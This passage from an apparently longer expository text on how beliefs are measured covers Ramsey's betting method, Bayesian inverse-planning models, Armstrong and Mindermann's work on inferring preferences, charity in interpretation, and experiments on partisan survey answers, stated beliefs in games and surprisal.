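The person must also have no other stake in whether the ice breaks. Kadane and Winkler's *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that such stakes can distort the probabilities an investigator obtains from lotteries, even when the payoffs themselves do not. Suppose that Olga has a fishing hut on the lake and a credence of 0.2 that the ice will break. She will need money if the hut sinks, so $100 is worth twice as much to her if the ice breaks. An investigator lets her choose between $100 if the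 ice breaks and a lottery ticket that pays $100 with chance q. The bet on the ice is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to her, and the ticket is worth q × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.2q. She is indifferent when q is one third, so an investigator who didn't know about the hut would put her credence at one third. The investigator couldn't detect the mistake from these choices, because someone with no hut and a credence of one third would make the same ones.

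Finally, the offer must not change the belief being tested, and a bet about the bridge would change Ben's. Since nobody is going to build the crane, an investigator would have to use smaller stakes or ask people to imagine the choice. But an answer about an imagined choice is still only a statement, so if Juliet's words and grades already disagree, her answers may just match her other statements.

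### Ramsey's method

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out a more general way of measuring belief in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. One of his examples is a traveller who thinks he is on the right road but isn't sure, and who sees someone he could ask on the far side of a field. How far he is willing to walk to ask depends on how much he doubts the road. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d. If p is his credence that the road is right, asking is worth r − f(d) to him and carrying on is worth pr + (1 − p)w. At the greatest distance he would walk, the two are equal, so

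p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

If the right destination is worth 10 more to him than the wrong one, and the worst detour he would accept loses him 2, his credence is 0.8.

This calculation takes the traveller's utilities for granted, but Ramsey showed how to measure those from choices alone too. He needed a proposition that the person thinks is as likely as not, and that is "ethically neutral", meaning that its truth makes no difference to her in itself. Heads on a coin toss will usually do. Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday than a week of overtime, but doesn't care whether she gets the holiday on heads and the overtime on tails or the other way round. She must then think that heads and tails are equally likely. Give the holiday a utility of 100 and the overtime a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a good dinner and tossing the coin for the holiday or the overtime, the dinner has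 a utility of 50. If she is indifferent between a cinema ticket and tossing the coin for the dinner or the overtime, the ticket has a utility of 25. The investigator can now offer her a choice between the cinema ticket for certain and a gamble that gives her the holiday if the ice breaks and the overtime if it holds. If she is indifferent again, her credence that the ice will break is 0.25.

Here the investigator doesn't have to persuade her that a lottery is fair, because her own choices show that she treats the coin as fair. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* has since developed a version of the theory without ethically neutral propositions. But every version requires her choices to be consistent. If she preferred the holiday to the dinner, the dinner to the overtime and the overtime to the holiday, no set of utilities would fit her preferences.

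Ramsey knew that real bets measure belief only roughly. An extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. Offering a bet may also change the opinion it is meant to measure. He compared this to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it, which can disturb the field.

Some philosophers went further and held that a credence is a disposition to bet at certain odds. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that this cannot be right. A person deciding whether to bet on something should consider how likely it would be if she made the bet, which can differ from how likely she thinks it is. For example, a woman may be 95 per cent sure that she will make no bets today, but she would be foolish to bet on that at any odds.

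Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who thinks some things are likelier than others but has no preferences about what happens. No bet interests him, so his degrees of belief can't consist in a willingness to bet. The case is also awkward for Hunter, who defines belief by what would serve a person's goals. A defender of the betting view could ask how the monk would bet if he came to want money, but his opinions might change along with his desires. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it through preferences. Bets can still be good evidence of degrees of belief in people who do want things, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without defining it.

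In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. This later view suits Juliet's case fairly well, because her choices in a debate might fit one probability that a given black student is brilliant, while her choices when grading might fit a lower one. If no single probability fits both, Ramsey's method will show that her choices are inconsistent, but we can't use it to tell which of them express her belief.

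### Working out beliefs and goals together

Outside the laboratory, observers can rarely arrange the choices a person faces, so they have to infer what she believes and wants from whatever she does. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed that people do this by running planning in reverse. They reason back from an action to the beliefs and goals that would have made it likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, applied the idea to beliefs and desires jointly.

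The rule for combining the evidence is Bayes' theorem. For a belief B, a goal G and an action A,

P(B, G | A) ∝ P(A | B, G) × P(B, G).

For each belief-goal pair, the observer multiplies the probability she gave it before seeing the action by the chance that someone with that belief and goal would act this way. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a neighbour sees Ben take the old road towards the bridge. She knows about the email, so she starts out 80 per cent sure that he believes the bridge is closed. She also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he wants to photograph the bridge rather than get to work, and she treats his belief and his goal as independent. These numbers are invented.

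| Ben believes the bridge is | Ben wants to | Probability beforehand | Chance he takes the old road | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | get to work | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.5625 |
| closed | get to work | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.1250 |
| open | take photographs | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.0625 |
| closed | take photographs | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.2500 |

Her probability that Ben thinks the bridge is open rises from 0.2 to 0.625, and her probability that he wants photographs rises from 0.1 to about 0.31. Then she notices a camera on the passenger seat. Suppose the camera is nine times as likely to be there if he is going to take photographs as if he isn't. The camera isn't direct evidence of what he believes. But after she updates on it, her probability that he thinks the bridge is open falls to about 0.32, because he may have chosen the route to take photographs, without being mistaken about the bridge.

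The chances in the fourth column must come from a theory of how people turn beliefs and goals into actions. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) assume that people are roughly rational. Their simulated agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and plans a route by weighing the value of its goal against the effort of getting there. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and β controls how reliably the agent picks the best one. With β at 2.5, the value that best fitted the first experiment, an agent choosing between two actions takes the better one about 92 per cent of the time if its expected utility is one unit higher.

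To test the model, the researchers showed people animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, he leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck parked nearby. He walks past it and round a building, where he sees a Lebanese truck in the only other parking space, then goes back to the Korean truck. Both the viewers and the model concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

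Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in scenarios like this. Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A version in which the student always knew where the trucks were failed to predict the belief ratings (−0.02), and a version that left out the effort of walking did little better (0.10). But a simple rule based on which way the student moved, with ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings, matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model (0.77), though it was much worse on desires (0.62).

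The belief ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that viewers were reasoning about a mind rather than following the movement. A second experiment gives better evidence. Viewers knew that the student liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed, but they could not see which cart stood where. In one animation, the student sees the north cart, goes to look at the west one, and returns to the north. Viewers inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west but closed, since otherwise he would have stayed in the west or gone on to look in the east. Over 19 scenarios, the model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, while the movement rule's was only 0.61 even with 48 fitted weights.

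These figures show how closely the model matches human observers, but they can't show how often those observers are right about real people, because the student was a triangle on a screen. The analysis also excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because the student's path made no sense for a rational agent. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational action, but it leaves open what an observer should infer when someone's behaviour looks irrational.

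### Goals and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how hard it would be for an AI system to learn what people value by watching them, given that people make systematic mistakes. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality and all of her biases, and it also has to account for mistakes that come from false beliefs. The paper then assumes, in the AI system's favour, that the system already knows what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching her.

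Even so, her behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out contrived ones, at least if simplicity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Ingrid might want nothing and happen to behave as she does. She might want, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing, and always succeed. Or she might want never to do what she is doing, and always fail. Once a program contains a full description of her behaviour, each of these explanations adds only a few lines. No explanation that fits her behaviour can be much shorter than that, because its goal and planner can be used to generate the same description.

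We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. On a sensible account of Ingrid, she wants to live and plans fairly well. We can reverse her goals and also reverse the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. On this second account, she wants to die but is very bad at planning for it. Both accounts predict the same behavior, and the second takes hardly any more code to describe.

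The paper also argues, but does not prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate. If this conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers. Even if it is false, the absurd accounts are almost as simple as the simplest one available, so simplicity gives little reason to reject them. Both claims assume that complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that expresses their preferred explanation in a single character.

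The same problem affects beliefs. Suppose a man switches between the ice and the crane when q is 0.3. He may think the ice has a 30 per cent chance of breaking. Or he may think the chance is 20 per cent and have a bias that makes him treat ice as riskier than he believes it is. Juliet's grades can be explained in the same two ways. She may believe that her black students are less able, or she may believe what she says and make a systematic error in turning that belief into grades. Even with a complete record of her grades, we couldn't tell which is true without some assumption about what kinds of errors people make.

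Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows a milder form of the difficulty. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his manner that he has the better hand, and hope to flatter him by losing. Alice is rational in both cases, so in practice we could tell them apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she pursues her goals sensibly.

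The inference becomes possible again if the observer adds normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that observation alone cannot supply. One example is the formula in the food-truck model, in which people usually do what seems best to them and make errors at random. This works for many tasks but fails when people repeat a mistake. Albahari's man with the burned-out bulb, for example, might flip the switch every evening. If an observer gives each slip a 5 per cent chance and treats the slips as independent, she will calculate a chance of 1 in 8,000 for three in a row and soon conclude that he thinks the lamp works.

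Researchers can also build particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the strength of each bias along with the person's goals. This helps only with biases the researchers have thought of. A more flexible approach starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

We could also look at how the agent reaches its decisions. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would have to establish that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really represented Bob's behaviour, and human brains don't have labelled variables.

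### Charity in interpretation

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Philosophers were trying to state those assumptions long before anyone wanted to program them into machines.

Donald Davidson approached the problem through language. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language can't work out what the speaker means without knowing what he believes, and can't learn much about what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson (1974), in *Belief and the basis of meaning*, argues that a theory must therefore supply both at once, and he takes decision theory, which infers credences and utilities together, as a guide. Ramsey's method also depends on interpretation, since its offers measure nothing unless the person understands them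 as the investigator does. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which tells the interpreter to look for a reading that makes the speaker consistent and, in Davidson's words, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that Davidson did not regard charity as optional. An interpreter who allowed that the speaker might be wrong about everything would have no way to start interpreting him.

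Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and wants to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis proposes six principles that the answer should satisfy. Three of them bear on cases like Juliet's:

- Charity requires that Karl believe and desire roughly what we would in his place. Lewis improves on the crude version, which would give Karl our own opinions, by allowing for his evidence and training. If the evidence he has seen would have misled us, we should expect it to have misled him.
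- Rationalization requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximising expected utility.
- Manifestation requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has some reason to deceive or keep a secret.

Rationalization plays the same role as the rational planner in the food-truck model, and Charity plays the same role as the observer's prior probabilities. Together they exclude the account of a woman who wants to die and keeps failing. A statistician would reject that account as unlikely, but Lewis rejects it because he thinks these principles implicitly define belief and desire, so that nothing counts as a person's beliefs and desires unless it more or less fits them. On his view, the absurd accounts of Ingrid don't describe goals at all.

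This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. It explains why we may ignore the most far-fetched interpretations, but it doesn't solve their practical problem, because a machine would still need the principles in a form precise enough to use. Lewis also claims only that almost every human has a system of beliefs and desires that fits the principles. Whether a language model has one is a separate question, and its training differs so much from ours that asking what we would believe in its place may not help much.

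The principles conflict in Juliet's case. Rationalization favours a belief that her black students are less able, since that would give her a reason for the grades. Manifestation favours the belief in equality that she sincerely professes, and so does Charity, given the research she has read. Having two principles on one side doesn't settle what she believes, because Lewis gives them no fixed weights and asks only that they hold for the most part. He also allows that the physical facts may leave some questions about a person's beliefs without a single correct answer.

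## Surveys and bets that pay for accurate answers

An observer who doesn't know what people want can give them a known incentive. A person answering a political survey may be trying to tell the truth, support her party or simply finish. Paying her for correct answers gives her a reason to choose the answer she thinks is most likely to be true, whatever else she wants.

Political scientists use this idea to study expressive responding, which means giving survey answers that are more partisan than one's actual perceptions. They ask Democrats and Republicans factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president, and offer a random half of them money for correct answers. They score each answer from 0 for the most Democratic response to 1 for the most Republican, then compare the gap between the parties' average scores with and without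 the offer. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold similar beliefs beforehand, so a clearly smaller gap in the half offered money must come from the offer.

*Expressive Survey Responding* (Malka and Adelman, 2022) describes in detail two sets of experiments from 2015 that made the method well known. John Bullock and colleagues found that the partisan gap fell from 11.8 per cent of the scale to 5.3 per cent when correct answers earned entries in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Markus Prior and colleagues measured how much more often people made mistakes that suited their party than mistakes that didn't. In one experiment the difference was 9.9 percentage points with neither payment nor a request for accuracy, 3.8 with payment, and 3.4 when the researchers only asked people to be accurate. But when the questions mentioned that the president at the time was George W. Bush,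 a Republican, neither the money nor the request reduced the bias.

The average effect is smaller than those early results suggest. Across 44 American studies with about 71,000 respondents, the parties' answers differ by about 19 per cent of the scale under ordinary conditions. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding lower this to about 14 per cent on average, a reduction of about a quarter. Paying for accurate answers reduces the gap by about a third, while asking for honesty reduces it by only about two percentage points.

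The same data show a good deal of common ground. Over 242 questions, the correlation between the average Democrat's answer and the average Republican's is 0.81 without any treatment and 0.86 with one. This means that the facts in question, or what both parties have heard about them, shape the answers more than party does, even though researchers picked these questions because they expected partisans to disagree. The parties may still disagree despite the high correlation, which would be perfect if Republicans always scored exactly 20 points higher.

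### Lying or reasoning on the spot

Suppose Ruth, a Republican, takes a survey in 2024, when the president is a Democrat. Half the shops in her town are advertising for staff, yet she says unemployment is rising. If she is offered money for a correct answer, she says it is falling. The change can be understood in two ways.

Ruth may have thought all along that unemployment was falling but said otherwise because she enjoyed criticising the president or didn't want to make Republicans look content. Or she may never have thought about the unemployment rate. In that case, she had to work out an answer on the spot, and the first thing that came to mind was that the president was doing a bad job. The offer of money then made her think for longer, and she remembered the signs.

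On the first account, Ruth's unpaid answer isn't an avowal, and payment uncovers a belief she already had. On the second, both answers are sincere judgments, and payment led her to a new one. Either way, the unpaid answer is more partisan than the information in her memory. The accounts differ on what she will think outside the survey. If she judges the economy just as hastily when she votes, her unpaid answer may be the better guide to her judgment then.

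Both accounts seem to predict that expressive responding will be more common among strong partisans, who have more loyalty to express or to be swayed by. Both also predict more of it among educated people, who are more likely to know which answer suits their side. The pooled data support neither prediction. Treatments shrink the gap by 17 per cent among people who merely lean towards a party, 27 per cent among weak partisans and 21 per cent among strong ones. They reduce the gap by 5.8 points among people who stopped at high school and 4.4 points among people with a graduate degree, a difference that is the opposite of the one predicted and could easily be due to chance. The effect does differ by race, with treatments removing nearly a third of the partisan bias in white respondents' answers but less than a tenth in Black respondents', and neither account explains why.

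Some studies can separate the two accounts by design. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Donald Trump's in 2017, labelled only A and B, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's was plainly larger, but about 15 per cent of Republicans chose Trump's, against 4 per cent of Democrats. Ruth's excuse doesn't apply here, because the answer is in front of the respondent and takes no memory or inference. A few people may have clicked carelessly, but that should be about as common in both parties, so the 11-point difference is good evidence of misreporting. It is also rather small, given how obvious the motive was. The method works only for claims that nobody looking at the evidence could believe.

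Official records provide another check on survey answers. After voting by post became a partisan issue in 2020, researchers asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted and compared the answers with the state's records. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. People can misremember how they voted, but the same was true of Republicans who had voted by post in all four previous elections.

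### Betting on the 2020 election

Paying for correct answers has two weaknesses. One is that respondents may look up the answers, and if they all did, the party gap would vanish whatever they had believed beforehand. Malka and Adelman point out that in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, payment narrowed the gap without making the answers more accurate, which suggests that few people looked them up. The other weakness, which is harder to dismiss, is that respondents may say what they think the researcher believes, since the researcher decides which answers earn money. A Republican who is certain of Trump's claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election might well expect a university to mark that answer wrong.

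In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) avoided both problems by letting people bet on a future event. In late November 2020, when Trump was predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office, they asked Republicans who would be president on 21 January, and 26.6 per cent said Trump. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one of which could win only if Trump was president that day and the other only if Biden was. Only 20.9 per cent chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted he would stay in power were apparently insincere.

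By July 2021 there was a rumour that Trump would return to the presidency by the end of August. This time Graham and Yair compared separate random groups, so that no earlier answer could influence anyone's bet. Among Republicans, 14.9 per cent said the rumour would come true when no money was at stake, and 14.5 per cent bet on it when they could win a $500 draw.

The stakes were lower than they look, because about a thousand people entered the first draw and nearly five thousand the second. A ticket was worth only about ten cents, even to someone sure of having picked the winner. Anyone who enjoyed backing Trump could do so very cheaply, though respondents may not have known how many others were taking part. The bets were also about what would follow from the alleged fraud, not whether it happened. Someone could sincerely believe that the election was stolen and still doubt that any court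 would act on it.

Graham and Yair used a list experiment to estimate how many people agreed with the claim of fraud itself. This method lets people endorse a statement without revealing that they have done so. One random group saw four statements about the election, such as "I voted in the election", and said how many they agreed with, but not which. A second group did the same with those four statements and a fifth, that Biden had won only because of voter fraud. The first group agreed with 1.17 statements on average and the second with 1.46. The groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference of about 0.28 means that roughly 28 per cent of the whole sample agreed with the fifth statement. Among Republicans the estimate was 52.7 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent who agreed when asked directly.

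This is weaker evidence of sincerity than the closeness of the two numbers suggests. The difference of 2.3 points has a standard error of 5.0, so the data are compatible with about one Republican in eight having misreported. A list also protects only people who worry about how their answer will look. It doesn't stop someone who likes to include the statement in their count as a small act of support. Graham and Yair therefore also asked some respondents to set their feelings aside and answer honestly, and let others say first that Biden was the wrong choice for the country, in case that was what they really wanted to express. Neither change made Republicans noticeably less likely to endorse the claim.

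People can sincerely endorse a claim without being confident of it. About half of those who endorsed the claim of fraud were confident of it, and the rest only thought it more likely than not. A bet between two tickets doesn't distinguish these groups, because someone with a credence of 0.51 chooses the same ticket as someone with a credence of 0.99.

### Unfamiliar claims and economic forecasts

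Most of this research uses claims that respondents may already have heard debated. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) tested how people judge claims when they have only their general outlook to rely on. They summarized 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, each in a short message, and altered half of the messages to contradict the evidence. Liberals and conservatives then judged which messages were true.

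In the first study, paid participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. Unpaid participants accepted 68 per cent of the true messages that suited their politics and 40 per cent of the true messages that didn't. For paid participants, the figures were 66 and 47 per cent. Across true and false messages, payment removed 34 per cent of the partisan bias. A second study raised the payment to $1.50 a message, but this removed only 22 per cent of the bias. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found that payment reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent for real news headlines, mostly because people became more willing to accept true news from the other side.

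The third study tested whether participants were using their politics only to break ties. Calling a message false now had no effect on pay. In the strictest version, calling a message true earned 50 cents if it was true and lost $1.50 if it wasn't. For someone whose credence in the message is p, the expected gain is

0.5p − 1.5(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 0.75. In the most lenient version the two amounts were the other way round, and the threshold was 0.25. If partisans had merely been guessing in their own side's favour, the bias should have largely disappeared under the strict rule. Payment did reduce it somewhat more there, by 39 per cent for true messages and 44 per cent for false ones, compared with 27 and 36 per cent under the lenient rule. But most of it remained, and Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistakes. That follows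 only if participants understood how the payments changed the odds they needed, which people clicking through 20 messages may not have worked out.

Participants might also have answered as they thought a social scientist would. If so, their real beliefs differed by party even more than the study shows.

Studies that pay people for accurate economic forecasts have given conflicting results. When Trump returned to office in 2025, Republicans became much more positive about the economy and Democrats much more negative, and some observers suspected that neither side meant it. In one study that April and May, Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict upcoming official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation, and promised a randomly chosen group $2 for a correct answer. Dolan (2025) reports in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* that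 Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with it. The change in the gap could easily be due to chance. Paid respondents took longer and looked up more information, but they reached the same partisan conclusions, and the thoughts they wrote down before answering were much like those of unpaid respondents.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, come close to the opposite conclusion. In September 2024 and again in March 2025, they asked Americans to forecast inflation over the coming year. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on how accurate their forecasts were. They measured the gap between the parties by calculating how far answers would have to move for the two parties' distributions to match. Paying for accuracy cut this distance by 75 per cent in the first survey and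 66 per cent in the second. It affected Republicans most while a Democrat was president and Democrats most after Trump returned to office, which is good evidence that politics had been influencing the unpaid answers.

But much of the reduction comes from extreme answers. In March 2025, unpaid Democrats expected inflation of 14.9 per cent on average, while unpaid Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6 per cent. Payment narrowed that gap from 16.5 points to 6.9. The medians, which extreme answers barely affect, were 3.2 points apart without payment and 2.0 points apart with it. Someone who forecasts inflation of 50 per cent may be protesting against the president or may have little idea what a normal rate is, and payment could make either person more careful. Payment also narrowed the range covered by the middle half of Democrats' answers from 12 points to 3. They may have reported their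 beliefs more honestly, but they may also have thought for longer or looked up a professional forecast. Rholes and Wabitsch call most of the gap "cheap talk", meaning answers that people don't believe and give because nothing is at stake. Their result shows that the unpaid answers were unreliable, but not that they were insincere.

### Whether paid answers guide behaviour

Even if payment does produce more honest answers, Malka and Adelman doubt that those answers reveal what will guide people's political behaviour. Outside a survey, nobody pays partisans to be accurate, and they can lose friends and standing by disagreeing with their own side. They risk almost nothing by admitting an inconvenient fact to a stranger for a few dollars, so on this view the paid answer is the less reliable guide to how they will act.

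One finding in their favour comes from Bullock and colleagues, who reported that people's factual beliefs predicted their votes considerably less well when the researchers had paid for the answers. Another comes from Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews, who paid everyone for correct answers but varied how the answers counted. The parties differed by about 5 points when each person's own answer decided whether she earned the money, and by about 13 when people voted in groups and earned money only if the majority was right. A single vote seldom decides the outcome, in a small group or in an election, so voters risk little by siding with their party.

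People can also accept a fact without changing their political views. Martin Bisgaard found that when partisans accepted bad economic news under their own party's government, they tended to decide that the government wasn't responsible for the economy. Similarly, a respondent who opposes the president and is paid two dollars to admit that unemployment is falling may stop giving the president credit for it.

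These findings are good evidence about what drives votes, but they don't show that unpaid answers are better measures of belief. If unpaid answers reflect party loyalty as well as belief, they would predict votes better because loyalty also affects how people vote. Votes also depend on people's goals, which makes it hard to infer beliefs from them. A Republican who privately doubts that the 2020 election was stolen may still vote for Trump, as a believer would, just because he wants his party to win.

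Reports and conduct sometimes agree. In April 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict the number of Covid cases that month. Democrats expected more than Republicans did, and paying for accuracy didn't narrow the gap. Location data from millions of phones showed that people in Republican-voting counties were also keeping their distance less. The survey and the phone data covered different people, so they match only at the group level and can't show that any particular person acted on her prediction.

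### Reported beliefs and moves in economic games

In laboratory games, researchers can directly compare a person's stated belief with a choice that ought to depend on it. In a typical game, two players each pick one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and their earnings depend on both picks. The researcher also asks each player how likely the other is to pick each action. A player's best response to her stated belief is the action that would earn her the most on average if that belief were right.

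Researchers usually pay for the stated beliefs as well as for the choices. Suppose a player reports a probability r that something will happen. A common rule gives her a chance of 1 − (1 − r)² of winning a fixed prize if it does happen, and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her overall chance of winning is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is highest when she reports r = p. As in the choice between the ice and the crane, her attitude to risk makes no difference. The penalty for a small lie is slight, though. Someone with a credence of 0.7 has a 79 per cent chance of winning if she says so and a 75 per cent chance if she says 0.9.

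Players often fail to act on the beliefs they report. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three actions each. On average, players failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven such studies, in which the share of best responses ranges from 52 to 89 per cent. The highest figure comes from games with only two actions, where a player choosing at random would choose the best response half the time. With three actions, random choice would give 33 per cent, so 52 per cent is a modest result.

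Players may be unsure what they believe. Wolff and Folli give the example of someone who accepts a bet on her football team because she puts its chances at 60 per cent. On the way home, she remembers that a top scorer is injured and lowers her estimate to 33 per cent, although she has learned nothing new. They propose that people hold a spread of possible beliefs and draw one from it each time they need to answer or act.

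For example, suppose a player chooses left or right and wins if her opponent chooses the other side. Two-thirds of the time she thinks the opponent has a 60 per cent chance of going left, and one-third of the time she thinks the chance is 45 per cent. If she draws a belief when she chooses and draws again independently when she reports, her choice will fit her report only when both draws favour the same side, which happens 4/9 + 1/9, or about 56 per cent, of the time. She would look badly inconsistent without having lied or held two conflicting attitudes.

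In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people chose one of four boxes and won €7 if someone from an earlier experiment had picked a different one. The best response was the box they thought the other person was least likely to have picked, and they chose it about 68 per cent of the time. Seeing more of the earlier choices, up to all 360, did not raise that figure. Wolff and Folli devised their theory after this disappointing result, which it can explain because evidence that contradicts a person's expectations may leave her less certain than before. They then predicted the results of two new experiments. In one, they asked people for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, and the answers often differed, broadly in the cases they had predicted. The other gave further evidence that people who are less certain of their beliefs act on them less consistently.

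Random draws can't be the whole explanation, because they would make reports and choices differ in no particular direction. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker allowed for random error in their statistical model and still rejected the hypothesis that the two came from the same beliefs. The reports showed deeper strategic thinking than the choices. According to an earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, players seemed to pay more attention to their opponents' incentives when stating beliefs than when playing. The question may have made them consider the opponent's point of view, much as a survey question makes Ruth think about unemployment for the first time. Her answer is then an elicited probability, the probability an agent reports when asked, which may differ from the credence that guides her decisions.

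If a question can prompt new thinking, it might also change what the player does next. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found little sign of this, but Rutström and Wilcox (2009), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking for beliefs under a payment rule changed how people played a repeated game of matching pennies. In this game, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they don't. The effect appeared only in the early rounds, and only for players who stood to win much more from one side of the coin than from the other. Simpler questions that carried no payment had no such effect. The payment, which was meant to make the measurement accurate, therefore seems to have caused the kind of disturbance Ramsey worried about in his comparison with an electric field.

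Rutström and Wilcox also compared the stated beliefs with inferred ones, which they estimated from what each player's opponents had done in earlier rounds. The inferred beliefs predicted players' choices better than the stated ones did. They still may not be what the players really believed, because the estimates assume that a player forms expectations from what she has seen and then acts on them. A player who switched sides after a loss out of habit, with no expectation about her opponent, could produce a similar pattern of choices.

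## Surprise as evidence of what an agent expected

Surprise can be evidence of a belief when a person's words and choices don't show whether she holds it. For example, a player may switch sides out of habit or because she expects her opponent to repeat his last move, and her choices alone may not show which. If the opponent then makes a different move, she has reason to be surprised only if she expected him to repeat the last one.

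Surprise is useful evidence partly because people cannot easily produce or suppress it. When Ben comes round the corner and sees the barriers across the bridge, he can hide his surprise from a passenger by saying nothing, but he would find it harder to control the moment's delay before he brakes. His surprise also depends on what he expected before he saw the barriers, whereas his answer to a question an hour later may not. By then he may have persuaded himself that he half remembered the closure all along, since people tend to overstate how well they foresaw an outcome once they know it. Surprise is still imperfect evidence, because anyone can fake a gasp, and someone who knows she is being watched for surprise can prepare herself for every outcome.

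### Felt surprise, outward signs and surprisal

Other people can only infer a feeling of surprise from outward signs, such as a longer look, wider pupils or a delay before speaking, and either the feeling or the signs can occur without the other. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, treats feeling surprise at an empty fridge and showing it as separate dispositions. A good poker player may feel surprise but show little of it.

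There is also a formal quantity, surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that an event had beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂ p.

An event with a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit of surprisal, and one with a probability of 0.05 has about 4.3 bits. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. Surprisal depends only on probability, so we can calculate it for a weather forecast or a language model without assuming that either feels anything.

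How surprised people feel doesn't depend only on surprisal. Any particular sequence of twenty coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, which is a surprisal of about 20 bits. Twenty heads in a row would astonish most people, but an equally improbable irregular sequence of heads and tails would not. People class the irregular sequence with thousands of others as "a mixture", and they expected a mixture. How surprised someone feels therefore depends on how she classifies what happened. She can also be startled without having had any relevant expectation, as when a car backfires behind her.

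### Comparing matched outcomes

A single surprised look is hard to interpret for these reasons, so investigators compare reactions to outcomes that match in every respect except the one they are studying. Suppose that Juliet gives a black student a 0.05 chance of writing an excellent essay, and gives a white student with the same record a 0.5 chance. These numbers are invented, but they determine how much surprisal each result would carry for her, in bits:

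| | Excellent essay | Ordinary essay |
|---|---|---|
| Black student | 4.32 | 0.07 |
| White student | 1.00 | 1.00 |

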